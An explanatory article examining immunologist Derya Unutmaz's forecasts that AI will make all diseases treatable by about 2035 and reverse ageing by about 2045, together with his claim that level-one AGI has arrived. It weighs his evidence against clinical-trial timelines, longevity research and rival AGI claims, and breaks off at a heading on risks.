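# Derya Unutmaz's predictions about AI curing diseases, extending lifespan and reaching AGI

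## Who is Derya Unutmaz, and what has he predicted?

Derya Unutmaz is an immunologist and professor at the Farmington, Connecticut, site of The Jackson Laboratory, a biomedical research institute. He has also drawn attention for his forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). He expects AI to let doctors treat every disease by about the mid-2030s and reverse ageing by about the mid-2040s. He also believes there is already an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can apply what it learns in one area to others, as people do. He makes these forecasts mostly in podcast interviews and on X, and news sites and blogs have repeated them, often in shortened form.

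### Career and ties to OpenAI

Unutmaz has a medical degree but does not see patients. He studies T cells, the immune cells that kill infected or cancerous cells or direct other immune cells. According to The Jackson Laboratory's profile of him, *Derya Unutmaz, M.D.*, his research covers how human T cells develop into different types, become active and keep one another in check, in healthy people and in infection, chronic disease and old age. The institute credits his group with work on how HIV disrupts the balance of T cell types. He also engineers T cells to attack tumours, including some that respond only when they detect two particular molecules together. By early 2025 he had been doing research for 35 years.

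Unutmaz was interested in computers before he was interested in medicine. He learned to program on a Commodore VIC-20 in high school, and in the early 1990s he read *The Age of Intelligent Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. Kurzweil's later book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) influenced him even more. In it, Kurzweil charted the growth of computing power and projected it forward to predict AGI by 2029 and a "singularity" by 2045, after which technology would change too fast for anyone to foresee the next step. Unutmaz based his own dates on that projection.

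His ties to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, are relevant to his praise of its models. He holds a ChatGPT Pro grant, according to the title of his best-documented interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Frontier Models for Frontier Science* (2025). *AI Revolution in Medicine*, a post on the technology blog iGotOffer, lists him among ten people OpenAI chose to test its most advanced models. He was an early tester of o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), released in September 2024. OpenAI has also published a case study on how GPT-5 helped his laboratory answer a long-standing question in immunology. When the science podcaster Rhonda Patrick interviewed him in 2026 for FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, she remarked that he could not say much about GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI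 model that had been in the news the day before. He is not an OpenAI employee, although an October 2025 blog post, *If you live the next ten years, you'll live another 50*, calls him an "OpenAI immunologist".

These ties give him a stake in the reputation of OpenAI's models and far more practice in using them than most biologists have. They do not explain his forecasts, because by his own account he had settled on the main dates about ten years before OpenAI existed. He also praises other companies' models. He told Patrick that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro do a good job of ordinary diagnosis, but that he prefers GPT-5.5 Pro for research and very hard cases.

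### The Biosingularity blog and the later interviews

Unutmaz set out his first dated forecasts on his blog, Biosingularity. He reasoned that computing was growing exponentially and that biology is also a kind of computation, only much more complex, so progress in biology should become exponential too. He started from Kurzweil's prediction that AI would reach the human level by 2029. It would then be good enough to apply to biology, first to disease and then to ageing. He told Patrick that he had written on the blog's "about" page that medicine should be able to treat all diseases by around 2035 and completely reverse ageing by around 2045. In the 2050s people would understand biology well enough to re-engineer it, a stage he calls Human 2.0.

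A year earlier, he had described the same blog less precisely. He told Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, that he had imagined AI would make all diseases treatable "within 20, 30 years" and that the reversal of ageing would follow by 2045. He coined the word "biosingularity" in 2005, according to Live Forever Club's *Aging will be cured within 20 years* (2025), a summary of another of his interviews. Counted from then, the range for disease would run from 2025 to 2035. The two accounts agree on ageing, but only the later one gives a firm date of 2035 for disease. In both he was recalling the blog two decades later, and he is vague about when he started it. He told Patrick that it was 25 years old, which would make it older than the book that inspired it.

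He was discussing AI and ageing on podcasts by 31 October 2024, the date of SVIC Podcast's *Can AI Cure Aging?* (2024). The slogan "Don't die in the next 10 years" comes from a conversation with Jon Hernández, who popularises AI on YouTube. Sources disagree on when it was uploaded. iGotOffer gives 23 January 2025, while the Orthodox Christian news site UOJ, in *Don't die in the next 10 years* (2025), gives 17 August 2025. January is more likely, because UOJ illustrated its story with a screenshot from X, which suggests that its staff had seen a clip reposted there in the summer. The forecasts fall due in the same years on either date.

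Labenz released his interview on 6 March 2025. The speakers' names are swapped for long stretches of the published transcript, so Unutmaz's forecast about disease appears under "Nathan Labenz". LEVITY, a podcast on the science of ageing, released the episode *Aging will be cured within 20 years* on 29 April 2025. The conversation with Patrick followed in 2026.

The table counts each due date from the year in which he spoke, except for the blog, where he named the years himself.

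| When | Forecast | Source | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000s, as he recalled it in 2026 | All diseases treatable | FoundMyFitness | about 2035 |
| | Ageing completely reversible | | about 2045 |
| | "Human 2.0" | | 2050s |
| January 2025 | Living 10 years brings another 5 | UOJ | 2035 |
| | Living 15 years brings another 50, "because we are going to solve aging" | | 2040 |
| March 2025 | Medicine will treat "every single disease in the next 10 years" | The Cognitive Revolution | 2035 |
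| | Abundant resources, diseases fixed and ageing reversed, "in the next decade or 15 years or whatever" | | 2035–2040 |
| April 2025 | "Aging will be cured within 20 years" (the episode's title) | LEVITY | by 2045 |
| | All major diseases cured and ageing solved in 10–20 years (a summary, not his words) | Live Forever Club | 2035–2045 |
| 2026 | Longevity escape velocity in "probably eight to 10 years" | FoundMyFitness | 2034–2036 |
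| | Cancer "100% curable, probably less than a decade" | | before 2036 |
| | Prevention of ageing in younger people "in the next decade or so" | | about 2036 |
| | Complete reversal of ageing in "probably 15, maximum 20 years" | | 2041–2046 |

### Treating, curing and reversing

In the interview with Labenz and, as he remembers it, on the blog, Unutmaz spoke of *treating* every disease. People who retell the forecast tend to write "cure." The difference changes what would count as success, because a treatment can control an illness without removing it, as today's drugs do with HIV.

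He does promise a cure for cancer. He told Patrick that it would be "100% curable", shortly after explaining that it is probably a hundred different diseases with hundreds of subtypes. He cited childhood leukaemia as a precedent, because some forms that were always fatal a few decades ago are now curable in 90 per cent of cases or more. In its written notes to the episode, FoundMyFitness weakened the claim to the possibility that *some* currently lethal cancers become treatable or curable within a decade, and warned against extending it to every type.

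He also makes two separate predictions about ageing. He expects that within about a decade, people now in their twenties or thirties will receive treatments that maintain the body's own repair, so that they stop ageing. People already 80 or 90 would need existing damage reversed, which he considers harder and expects later. In the Hernández interview he said medicine would return people of 80 or 100 to the biological state of a 20-year-old. By 2026 he was giving the target as "age 30, 40, whatever".

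LEVITY's hosts introduced Unutmaz as an ally of Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who leads Google DeepMind. Hassabis has made a bolder forecast about disease than Unutmaz. He had told the television programme *60 Minutes* that AI could help cure every disease within five to ten years, which would be 2030 to 2035. Unutmaz goes further than Hassabis by also predicting the end of ageing.

### Longevity escape velocity

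Longevity escape velocity is the hypothetical point at which medical progress adds more than a year to remaining life expectancy each year. Unutmaz credits the term to Aubrey de Grey, a biomedical gerontologist who published a paper on it in 2004. *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007) is a transcript of de Grey's talk on the idea at the 2006 Singularity Summit.

Let *R* be the number of years a person can expect to live from now, and *g* the number of years that medical progress adds to that figure in one calendar year. A year later, the person has lived one of those years and gained *g*, so they can expect to live *R* − 1 + *g* more years. If *g* is below 1, their remaining years still decrease, but more slowly than they would without medical progress. If *g* is exactly 1, their remaining years stay the same, and if it is above 1, they increase.

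Suppose, using invented numbers, that *g* is 0.2 for the next ten years and 1.5 after that. Someone with 12 expected years left loses 0.8 of a year annually and has 4 left at the end of the decade. Their remaining life expectancy then rises by half a year annually, to 9 years after another decade and 14 after two. Someone who starts with 7 expected years reaches zero in the ninth year, shortly before *g* rises. The difference between these two people is the reason for the advice "don't die in the next 10 years." Life expectancy is an average, though, and passing the threshold would not protect anyone from accidents.

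Unutmaz illustrates escape velocity with a patient who, ten years from now, has an incurable cancer and a year or two to live. Within that year a new treatment arrives and adds 10 or 15 years. He sees early signs of this process in the GLP-1 drugs used against obesity, which he believes add about five to ten years to the lives of people who are obese or chronically ill. FoundMyFitness' *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research* describes the SELECT trial, in which the GLP-1 drug semaglutide reduced deaths over about 3.3 years among people with overweight or obesity and established cardiovascular disease. His estimate extrapolates well beyond the length of that trial. Even if it proved right, it would be a single gain, and escape velocity requires a gain of more than a year every year.

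### Ten years for fifty

The fullest version of the Hernández quotation, printed by UOJ, has two steps: "if you live 10 years, you're going to live another 5 years", and people who live 15 years will live another 50. The extra five years would carry a person to year 15, when ageing itself would become curable. If the count starts in 2025, better treatments would modestly extend life in 2035 and ageing would be solved in 2040.

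Later retellings left out most of that structure. iGotOffer opened its article with a version in which people who live another ten years gain fifty more, and the October 2025 blog post made the same claim in its title. This shorter version puts the solution to ageing five years earlier and omits the intermediate stage, in which medicine has improved considerably but people still grow old.

The headline version misstates what Unutmaz said in January 2025, but he has not done much to correct it, and it is close to how he now talks when he is not giving dates. When Patrick reminded him of his advice to survive the next 10 to 15 years to gain an extra 50, he answered that it might take less time, and he ended by telling listeners to "try not to die for the next 10 years". In the same answer, he said complete age reversal was 15 to 20 years away.

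### Have the dates moved?

In 2026, Unutmaz said he felt he had been "too conservative" in the blog, but his recent dates hardly differ from the old ones. For disease, he gave about 2035 in the blog, as he recalls, and 2035 again in March 2025. His 2026 forecast for cancer falls just before 2036. For ageing, he gave about 2045 in the blog. In early 2025 he gave earlier dates, 2040 to Hernández and between 2035 and 2040 to Labenz. He then said "within 20 years" in the LEVITY episode, which made 2045 the outer limit again, and the range he gave Patrick, 2041 to 2046, includes 2045.

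If Unutmaz remembers his blog's "about" page accurately, his prediction about disease has had the same target date for two decades. The goal was about 30 years away when he started the blog and ten years away in 2025. This consistency counts somewhat in his favor, because predictions of great breakthroughs are often pushed back as the years pass.

In January 2025, Unutmaz said ageing would be solved in 15 years. In 2026 he said 15 to 20 years, so his predicted date moved at least a year later. These are round numbers given in conversation, sometimes followed by "or whatever", so a shift of a few years may mean nothing. But he also says progress is faster than he expected when he wrote the blog. If so, his predicted date should now be well before 2045, yet his 2026 estimate puts it between about 2041 and 2046.

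## Why does he expect cures so soon, and what do critics answer?

Unutmaz's dates began as a projection of Kurzweil's curves. He now supports them with an argument about how AI will speed up each stage of medical research, and he gave the fullest version in the 2026 interview with FoundMyFitness:

1. AI models improve exponentially.
2. They interpret data and choose experiments in hours, where a laboratory needs months.
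3. With enough data and computing power, they make a digital twin possible within five to ten years. This is a computer model of one person's biology, detailed enough to predict how that person would respond to a treatment.
4. Digital twins cut clinical trials from years to months or weeks.
5. Patients receive treatments designed and manufactured for them on demand.

AI models are improving fast, and Unutmaz already uses them to analyse data and plan experiments. But nobody has yet built a digital twin of the kind he describes, and both the shorter trials and the made-to-order drugs depend on one.

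### Faster research

Unutmaz expects the next ten years to bring as much progress as the last century. Much of his confidence comes from using the models himself. GPT-4 searched the literature for him, saving hours or days. Later reasoning models could plan, so he began giving them whole data sets. GPT-5.5 Pro once worked for 112 minutes on millions of measurements from immune cells, then produced a 40-page report on what the data might mean and what to ask next. His laboratory had spent months on similar data sets without fully understanding them. He also asks models to rank experiments. He says a model can pick the two most informative out of a hundred, and that his laboratory can finish those in a few weeks.

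These time savings apply to only part of the process of developing a new drug. If researchers need *D* years to find a treatment and *C* years to test it in people, AI that makes the search *s* times faster cuts the total from *D* + *C* to *D*/*s* + *C*, which is never less than *C*. If each stage takes five years, even instant discovery would only halve the wait. Faster AI therefore cannot keep speeding up medicine unless testing gets faster too. Unutmaz accepts this, and told Patrick that applying AI to clinical trials and regulation was the more important part of the problem.

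### The T cell experiment

His best-documented example of AI interpreting data concerns an experiment from 2022. His laboratory activated some CD4+ T cells, which direct other immune cells, with little glucose and others with deoxyglucose, a molecule that resembles glucose and stops cells from using it. After two days the researchers washed out the treatment and let the cells multiply for two weeks. The cells given deoxyglucose became Th17 cells, which drive inflammation, far more often than the cells given little glucose. The researchers had expected similar results because both treatments deprive cells of energy. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped immunologist Derya Unutmaz solve a 3-year-old mystery* (2026), the laboratory could not explain the difference and shelved the experiment.

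In 2025 Unutmaz uploaded a figure of the results to GPT-5 Pro. His own account appears in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), a collection of case studies by OpenAI staff and outside scientists. After 17 minutes the model offered four explanations, which could all be true. Unutmaz was most impressed by one involving interleukin-2 (IL-2), a signalling protein that discourages T cells from becoming Th17 cells. T cells detect IL-2 through a receptor that needs sugar chains to reach the cell surface and stay there. Deoxyglucose disrupts N-linked glycosylation, the process that attaches those chains. The cell then has fewer working receptors, responds less to IL-2 and becomes a Th17 cell more easily. Low glucose disrupts the chains less, which would explain its weaker effect. Unutmaz wrote that this idea had not occurred to his group.

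In its article, OpenAI instead writes that deoxyglucose interferes with the production of IL-2 itself, which conflicts with the laboratory's own data. In *Modulation of glucose metabolism by 2-Deoxy-D-Glucose (2DG)*, a 2022 preprint from Unutmaz's group, Chen, Kozhaya and colleagues found that treated cells released as much IL-2 as untreated ones but had less of the IL-2 receptor.

GPT-5 Pro also suggested ways to test its explanation. One was to add mannose, a sugar that restores the chains without restoring the cell's energy supply. Unutmaz's laboratory had already tried this a few weeks after the original experiment, and mannose had reversed the effect. The result was in the preprint, so he concedes that the model may have had access to it. He considered two other proposals more important: blocking glycosylation with a different drug, and manipulating the IL-2 signal directly. His group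 had done neither by November 2025, and OpenAI's article of June 2026 mentions no later test. In his conclusions he nevertheless praises "testable next steps that held up in the lab," although the only recommended step for which he reports a matching result is the mannose experiment, which was done before the model suggested it.

Much of the explanation had also already been published. Chen and colleagues had suggested N-linked glycosylation as a possible cause, shown that mannose restored the IL-2 receptor, and cited earlier work linking reduced glycosylation to Th17 cells. Araujo, Khim and colleagues had demonstrated the mechanism in mouse cells in *Glycolysis and glutaminolysis cooperatively control T cell function* (2017). When they reduced the branching of the sugar chains, the cells kept fewer IL-2 receptors on their surface and more of them became Th17 cells. Deoxyglucose also reduced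 branching and caused more cells to become Th17 cells.

Bubeck and colleagues put the GPT-5 Pro case in their chapter on the "independent rediscovery of known results", while their chapter on new results contains only mathematics and theoretical computer science. GPT-5 Pro worked out in minutes what a group of specialists had missed for about three years, even though they had most of the information needed. This supports Unutmaz's claim that AI speeds up interpretation. It is weaker evidence that AI can discover biology nobody knows, which curing every disease would require.

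### Predicting unpublished experiments

Unutmaz then asked GPT-5 Pro to predict an unpublished result from his laboratory. The laboratory had briefly treated CD8+ T cells, the kind that kill other cells, with deoxyglucose and engineered them to attack lymphoma. The model predicted that they would kill more cancer cells over three days, though perhaps not in the first 24 hours. The laboratory had seen stronger killing. Unutmaz told OpenAI that this was when he felt the models "really, truly understand".

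GPT-5 Pro could not have looked up that result, but its training data could have included similar ones. *Inhibiting glycolytic metabolism enhances CD8+ T cell memory and antitumor function*, by Sukumar, Liu and colleagues, described a comparable effect in 2013. Unutmaz had also just shown the model that deoxyglucose lowers two receptors, PD-1 and LAG-3, that restrain T cells from attacking tumours. With that information, stronger killing was the natural guess.

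In 2026 he told FoundMyFitness that GPT-5 Pro and several other models had predicted the course of a complex two-week experiment 80 to 90 per cent correctly. When he repeated the test with GPT-5.5 Pro, the figure was about 98 per cent. He did not say how many predictions he had counted, what made one correct or whether anyone else had checked the marking. The 98 per cent may not measure accuracy, because he explained it by comparing the model's answer with what he would have predicted himself.

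Such a score also depends on how many of the outcomes an informed person could have guessed. Suppose an experiment has 50 outcomes, 45 of which follow from textbook knowledge. A model that gets only those 45 right scores 90 per cent without predicting anything surprising. A model that scores 98 per cent gets 49 right, including at least four of the five surprising ones. The improvement Unutmaz reports could therefore be important, but to demonstrate it he would need to record predictions for experiments nobody has run yet and have someone else score them.

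### Building a digital twin

Unutmaz's proposed digital twin would combine a person's genes, metabolism, immune system, gut bacteria and behaviour, and track how they change over time. To build it, he would first measure every cell type in the laboratory until AI could simulate cells and then tissues. He would also collect data from about a million people, including how far they can walk, how much they can lift and how well they think. He expects this to take thousands of times more computing power than is available now.

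Missing data is the first obstacle, and Unutmaz raises it himself. He estimates that scientists know "maybe 10, 20%" of biology. He also says today's models are too static to simulate how a cell's behaviour depends on what happened next to it a few minutes earlier. He answers that scientists and automated laboratories will generate far more data. AI can speed up the planning and analysis of that work, but cells still take days or weeks to grow, and researchers have to follow people for years to see how they age.

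He also argues that AI can predict a great deal from incomplete data. He cites a study that used UK Biobank, a database on about half a million people. He says a model in the study used a few hundred measurements per person to predict about a thousand diseases before they appeared.

But predicting who will fall ill is easier than predicting what a drug will do. A model can learn from medical records that people with high levels of some blood protein often develop heart disease. The records may not show whether lowering the protein would help, because the protein could be a result of heart damage instead of its cause. A digital twin has to predict the effect of lowering it, and for a new drug there are no past patients to learn from. According to the written notes to the FoundMyFitness episode, disease predictions likewise do not prove that acting on them would change the outcome.

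### Shortening trials

Unutmaz expects digital twins to speed up trials mainly by helping researchers choose patients. If twins can identify the people who will respond to a drug, researchers can test it on them alone. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's average effect. If a drug helps only one person in five, its average effect across all patients is a fifth of its effect on those it helps. A trial limited to the people it helps would therefore need about 1/25 as many patients.

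A smaller trial is not always faster, though. Researchers testing a drug to prevent heart attacks still have to wait to see who has one. Small trials also miss rare side effects. Unutmaz himself discussed one such side effect, inflammation of the heart muscle after COVID-19 vaccination, which he said affected between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 young people. Researchers need to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 10,000.

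He replies that researchers need not wait decades to see whether a treatment against ageing works, because they could see within weeks if an 80-year-old walks farther, breathes better and thinks more sharply. Those improvements would be good evidence of better health, but they would not show how long the benefit lasts or whether the treatment causes cancer years later.

To judge safety, he expects doctors eventually to rely on the digital twin's predictions, as passengers come to trust self-driving cars after enough safe journeys. But researchers can build a similar safety record for the twin only by comparing its predictions with what happens to real patients. They would have to run many trials at ordinary speed before they could safely shorten later ones. Unutmaz agrees that this validation will be slow and says it is why his forecast needs about a decade.

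After that, he imagines an AI that analyses a patient's genome, designs a drug and orders it from a factory, which delivers it the following week. He sees an early version of this in the work of an Australian computer scientist who used ChatGPT and other models to design an mRNA vaccine for his dog's cancer. Unutmaz says the dog received the vaccine within about three months and the tumour began to shrink. But there were no untreated animals for comparison, so this one case cannot show that the vaccine was responsible. Doctors would have the same difficulty judging whether any drug made for a single patient had worked.

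### When would a drug have to enter trials?

Unutmaz predicts that medicine will treat every disease by 2035. Even if AI could discover drugs instantly, they would still have to enter human trials early enough to finish them by then. He estimates that human testing takes "five years, maybe sometimes longer", about half the industry average. In *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, put the average time from the first human trial to approval at 10.5 years and found that only 7.9 per cent of the drugs that entered trials were eventually approved.

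| Time from first human trial to approval | Latest start for approval by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|
| 10.5 years (industry average) | mid-2025 |
| 5 years (Unutmaz's figure for human testing) | end of 2030 |
| 1 year | end of 2034 |
| 3 months | end of September 2035 |

At the average pace of treatment development, it is already too late to meet the deadline. Some treatments take much less time. The first COVID-19 vaccines went from human trials to authorisation in under a year, but they had exceptional funding, and the infection was so common that the trials produced results within months.

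Failures make the task harder, because at a success rate of 7.9 per cent researchers need about 13 candidates for each approval. As an illustration, if a thousand diseases still lacked a treatment, about 13,000 candidates would have to enter trials in time. Even if AI tripled the success rate, more than 4,000 would still be needed.

Unutmaz is counting on digital twins to remove this bottleneck, but on his own schedule they arrive late. In 2026 he expected them in five to ten years, between 2031 and 2036. His date for treating all diseases is about 2035. If the twin arrives in 2031, about four years remain to validate it, persuade regulators to accept it, and then test and manufacture treatments for every remaining disease. A five-year trial that began in 2031 would end in 2036. If the twin arrives in 2036, the deadline will already have passed. The two forecasts are compatible only if the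 twin comes early and regulators accept its predictions almost immediately.

### Institutions and the pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. Like Unutmaz, they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Applied to medicine, their argument would mean that regulators, hospitals and insurers have to change how they work before digital twins could replace long trials.

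Unutmaz has seen this resistance himself. He told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that medicine was slower than science to adopt AI, and that some physicians he knew used ChatGPT without admitting it. He expects it to fade as the benefits become obvious, and says scientists' attitudes had begun to change in the summer of 2024. But approving a drug based on a simulation is a bigger step than using a chatbot, because the regulator has to answer for the harm if the simulation is wrong.

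### Limits to life extension

A separate objection to his predictions about ageing is that gains in life expectancy have slowed. S. Jay Olshansky, who studies human longevity at the University of Illinois Chicago, and three colleagues found this slowdown in death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), they concluded that no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can markedly slow ageing.

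That exception is what Unutmaz predicts, so the study does not refute him, but it weakens his idea that cures for separate diseases will add up to longevity escape velocity. Very old people often develop several conditions at once, so someone cured of cancer at 85 may die of heart failure at 88. Even if he is right that every disease will be treatable by 2035, much longer lives would still depend on a treatment for ageing.

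Unutmaz believes such a treatment is possible because scientists can already erase the signs of age in single cells. They cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell in the 1990s, and they can now turn adult cells back into stem cells. If this works in a laboratory dish, he asks, why not in a whole body? He also says it will be difficult. Partial reprogramming, which resets a cell's age markers without erasing its identity, does not fix all the damage that cells accumulate. The surroundings in an old body would soon make rejuvenated cells age again. Doctors also cannot simply replace the brain's neurons, because the patient would lose memories and identity. When Patrick asked how to reverse ageing in the brain, he said he "would have to ask AI to figure that out", then suggested replacing a tiny fraction of neurons each month or year.

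## Does he think AGI has arrived?

Unutmaz told FoundMyFitness in 2026 that "we have already achieved what I call level one AGI". He added that today's models still lack a lasting memory, the ability to learn from experience and a grasp of the physical world. His medical forecasts depend more on the superintelligence he expects later than on level one AGI.

### His definition and its levels

Unutmaz considers an AI general if it can transfer its abilities between unrelated areas, unlike game-playing programs. A computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo later beat a champion at Go, a much harder game, but neither program could do anything else. He says a *general* AlphaGo would be able to go from playing Go to solving a problem in ageing.

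He thinks large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, acquired this ability more easily than he had expected. As evidence, he says GPT-5 Pro can reason about experiments of his that were not in its training data, and can design a new experiment when he tells it to approach the task like a video game.

That is an easier test than the one he sets for AlphaGo, which would have to move from Go to biology without training in biology. GPT-5 Pro's training data already included a great deal about both video games and immunology, so it only had to combine two familiar subjects. Scientists often get new ideas this way, but it is not the same as mastering an unfamiliar subject.

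The next level on his list is memory. Chatbots remember some facts about their users, but they do not keep a continuous record of their work as a scientist does. The level after that is self-learning. Companies release models in a fixed form, so a model does not get better at a job by doing it. Unutmaz said AI companies expected real-time learning "maybe by next year", meaning 2027.

He also requires physical intelligence, the sense of objects and movement that lets a small child know a dropped toy will fall. He considers this the true human-level intelligence because it evolved over millions of years before people had language. He dates language to the last 10,000 to 20,000 years, which is far too recent, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. Robots still lack physical intelligence, and he notes that training one to behave like a child is harder than getting GPT-5 to solve a very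 difficult mathematics problem.

He numbers the levels of AGI loosely. He called self-learning "maybe" level three, added that the number did not matter, and then called physical intelligence both the third level and the final one. He also describes self-learning as a level of AGI and as the ability that turns AGI into superintelligence. If both descriptions are right, superintelligence would follow almost as soon as AGI was complete.

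### From self-learning to superintelligence

Unutmaz defines superintelligence as AI with the combined intelligence of humanity. He expects it to emerge once AI can train itself, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than people can train it.

How much progress would speed up is determined by how hard each improvement is to find. Suppose an AI takes 12 months to build a better version of itself, and each new version takes half as long as the one before to build its successor. The steps take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and always total less than 24 months. But if each improvement is twice as hard to find as the last, the AI's greater ability only offsets the greater difficulty, and every step takes 12 months. Unutmaz's forecast depends on something close to the first case.

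AI already helps to train AI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Other models played a significant role in supervising its training, a first for the company, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That is a step towards self-training, but it is different from a model that keeps learning as it works.

Unutmaz expects superintelligence to do in a day what thousands of scientists do in a year, which would equal the output of at least 365,000 scientists working at once. He told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that such a system would combine physics, chemistry and biology, simulate how individual molecules interact, and make it possible to reverse ageing. In 2026 he said people would eventually trust its judgement of a drug almost completely, without even checking biomarkers, the measurable signs of a drug's effect in the body.

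Level one AGI can't do any of this, so his dates for curing disease and ageing could be wrong even if he is right that AGI has arrived.

### From "maybe" to "already"

His claim goes back to September 2024, when he tried o1-preview. He asked it for ideas on engineering T cells to fight cancer and told it to take inspiration from battle royale games, in which players confined to one area search for resources and eliminate one another. T cells also compete inside a tumour, and they often become too exhausted to kill cancer cells effectively. The model suggested a couple of ideas that Unutmaz said he had not considered. In March 2025 he called this "kind of the first early AGI moment maybe".

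Unutmaz had already thought of the comparison and gave it to o1-preview in his prompt. Noticing that a tumour resembles a battle royale game may be the hardest part of this kind of transfer. His laboratory had also run experiments based on his own version of the idea. He said they "kind of worked" and that his group would publish them "very soon". Even when published, the results would test only his ideas, not the ones o1-preview added.

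His accounts of the episode have become more enthusiastic over time. When he first wrote about o1 pro, a more powerful later model, he said he could have come up with most of o1-preview's battle royale ideas himself. He was far more impressed by o1 pro, which proposed making T cells adapt to increasingly difficult challenges and suggested that stimulating them too often might be what exhausts them. By March 2025 he was crediting o1-preview, too, with ideas that were new to him. In a 2026 interview, he told Romain Huet of OpenAI that o1-preview's answer had almost moved him to tears, according to 张's *OpenAI访谈科学家*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI places his "aha" moment a year after the o1-preview episode, in late 2025, when GPT-5 Pro explained his shelved T cell experiment.

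Unutmaz's amazement at each new model is a poor guide to when AI became general, though it may well have been sincere, since each model was better than the last. Between 2025 and 2026, his wording went from "maybe" to "already achieved". By then he had also divided AGI into levels, and his claim covered only the lowest, which made it easier to defend.

Unutmaz often cites Kurzweil's prediction that AGI will arrive in 2029. Level one would be at least three years ahead of that date. But Unutmaz takes Kurzweil's prediction to mean human-level AI, which Unutmaz says requires physical intelligence. On that reading, the AGI Kurzweil predicted has not arrived, and 2029 could still be right.

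### Who else says AGI is here?

Four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in a February 2026 comment in *Nature* that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 already met Alan Turing's criteria for general intelligence, according to the news summary *UC San Diego Faculty Declare AGI Has Arrived in Nature Comment* (2026). Their claim is less qualified than Unutmaz's. Turing, a British mathematician, proposed in 1950 judging a machine by whether a questioner could tell it from a person in a written conversation. A model can pass such a test without a body or a lasting memory. By this standard, AGI arrived in early 2025, when GPT-4.5 came out, around the time Unutmaz told The Cognitive Revolution about a "maybe" AGI moment.

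OpenAI defines AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*. When OpenAI introduced Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", this time crediting Astra. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, Fortune (2026) reported. Huang did have one, since OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips and his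 post promised 400,000 more, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He may still be right, but nobody can check without a definition. Unutmaz does define AGI, and he says which parts are missing.

Forrester, a research firm, agreed that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but it also criticised Marcus for switching from a definition of AGI he had helped write to ten requirements from a bet he had made. Forrester thought several of those requirements described superintelligence. After Huang's earlier claim, Kahn (2026) noted in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that there was still no universally accepted definition of AGI, and that recent research papers had concluded it had not been reached.

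### What is in dispute besides the word?

Some of the disagreement is about what AI can do. The best evidence for the kind of generality Unutmaz describes may be a result that came after his 2026 interview with Patrick. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9 per cent. That benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules as it plays. Doing this is much closer to his AlphaGo example than answering a prompt that supplies the comparison.

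AI is also exceptionally strong in mathematics. Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and OpenAI reports that Astra had already helped to solve long-open problems. But unlike a proof, which a computer can check, an idea about T cells has to be tested in a laboratory. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

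AI can still fail at things people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are simple for people, based on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly different versions of a question, their average fell to 86 per cent.

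Small error rates matter more when an AI works alone. If a task has 20 steps and the AI has a 97 per cent chance of getting each one right, it will finish without a mistake only about 54 per cent of the time. An AI that notices and corrects its errors will do better. Reliability therefore matters much more for OpenAI's definition, which requires a "highly autonomous" system, than for Unutmaz's level one.

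Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. This fits Unutmaz's view that AI is weaker at handling the physical world than language, although a robot needs to do more than understand pictures.

The rest of the dispute is about what "AGI" means. Someone who thinks AGI must have a lasting memory and a body could agree with Unutmaz about everything GPT-5 Pro can and cannot do, and still say that AGI has not arrived. More test results would not settle that disagreement, but they could show whether AI can handle unfamiliar problems in a laboratory, how quickly it becomes reliable, and whether learning on the job makes it improve faster and faster. Those are also the questions that matter for Unutmaz's medical forecasts.

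### Is he worried about the risks?

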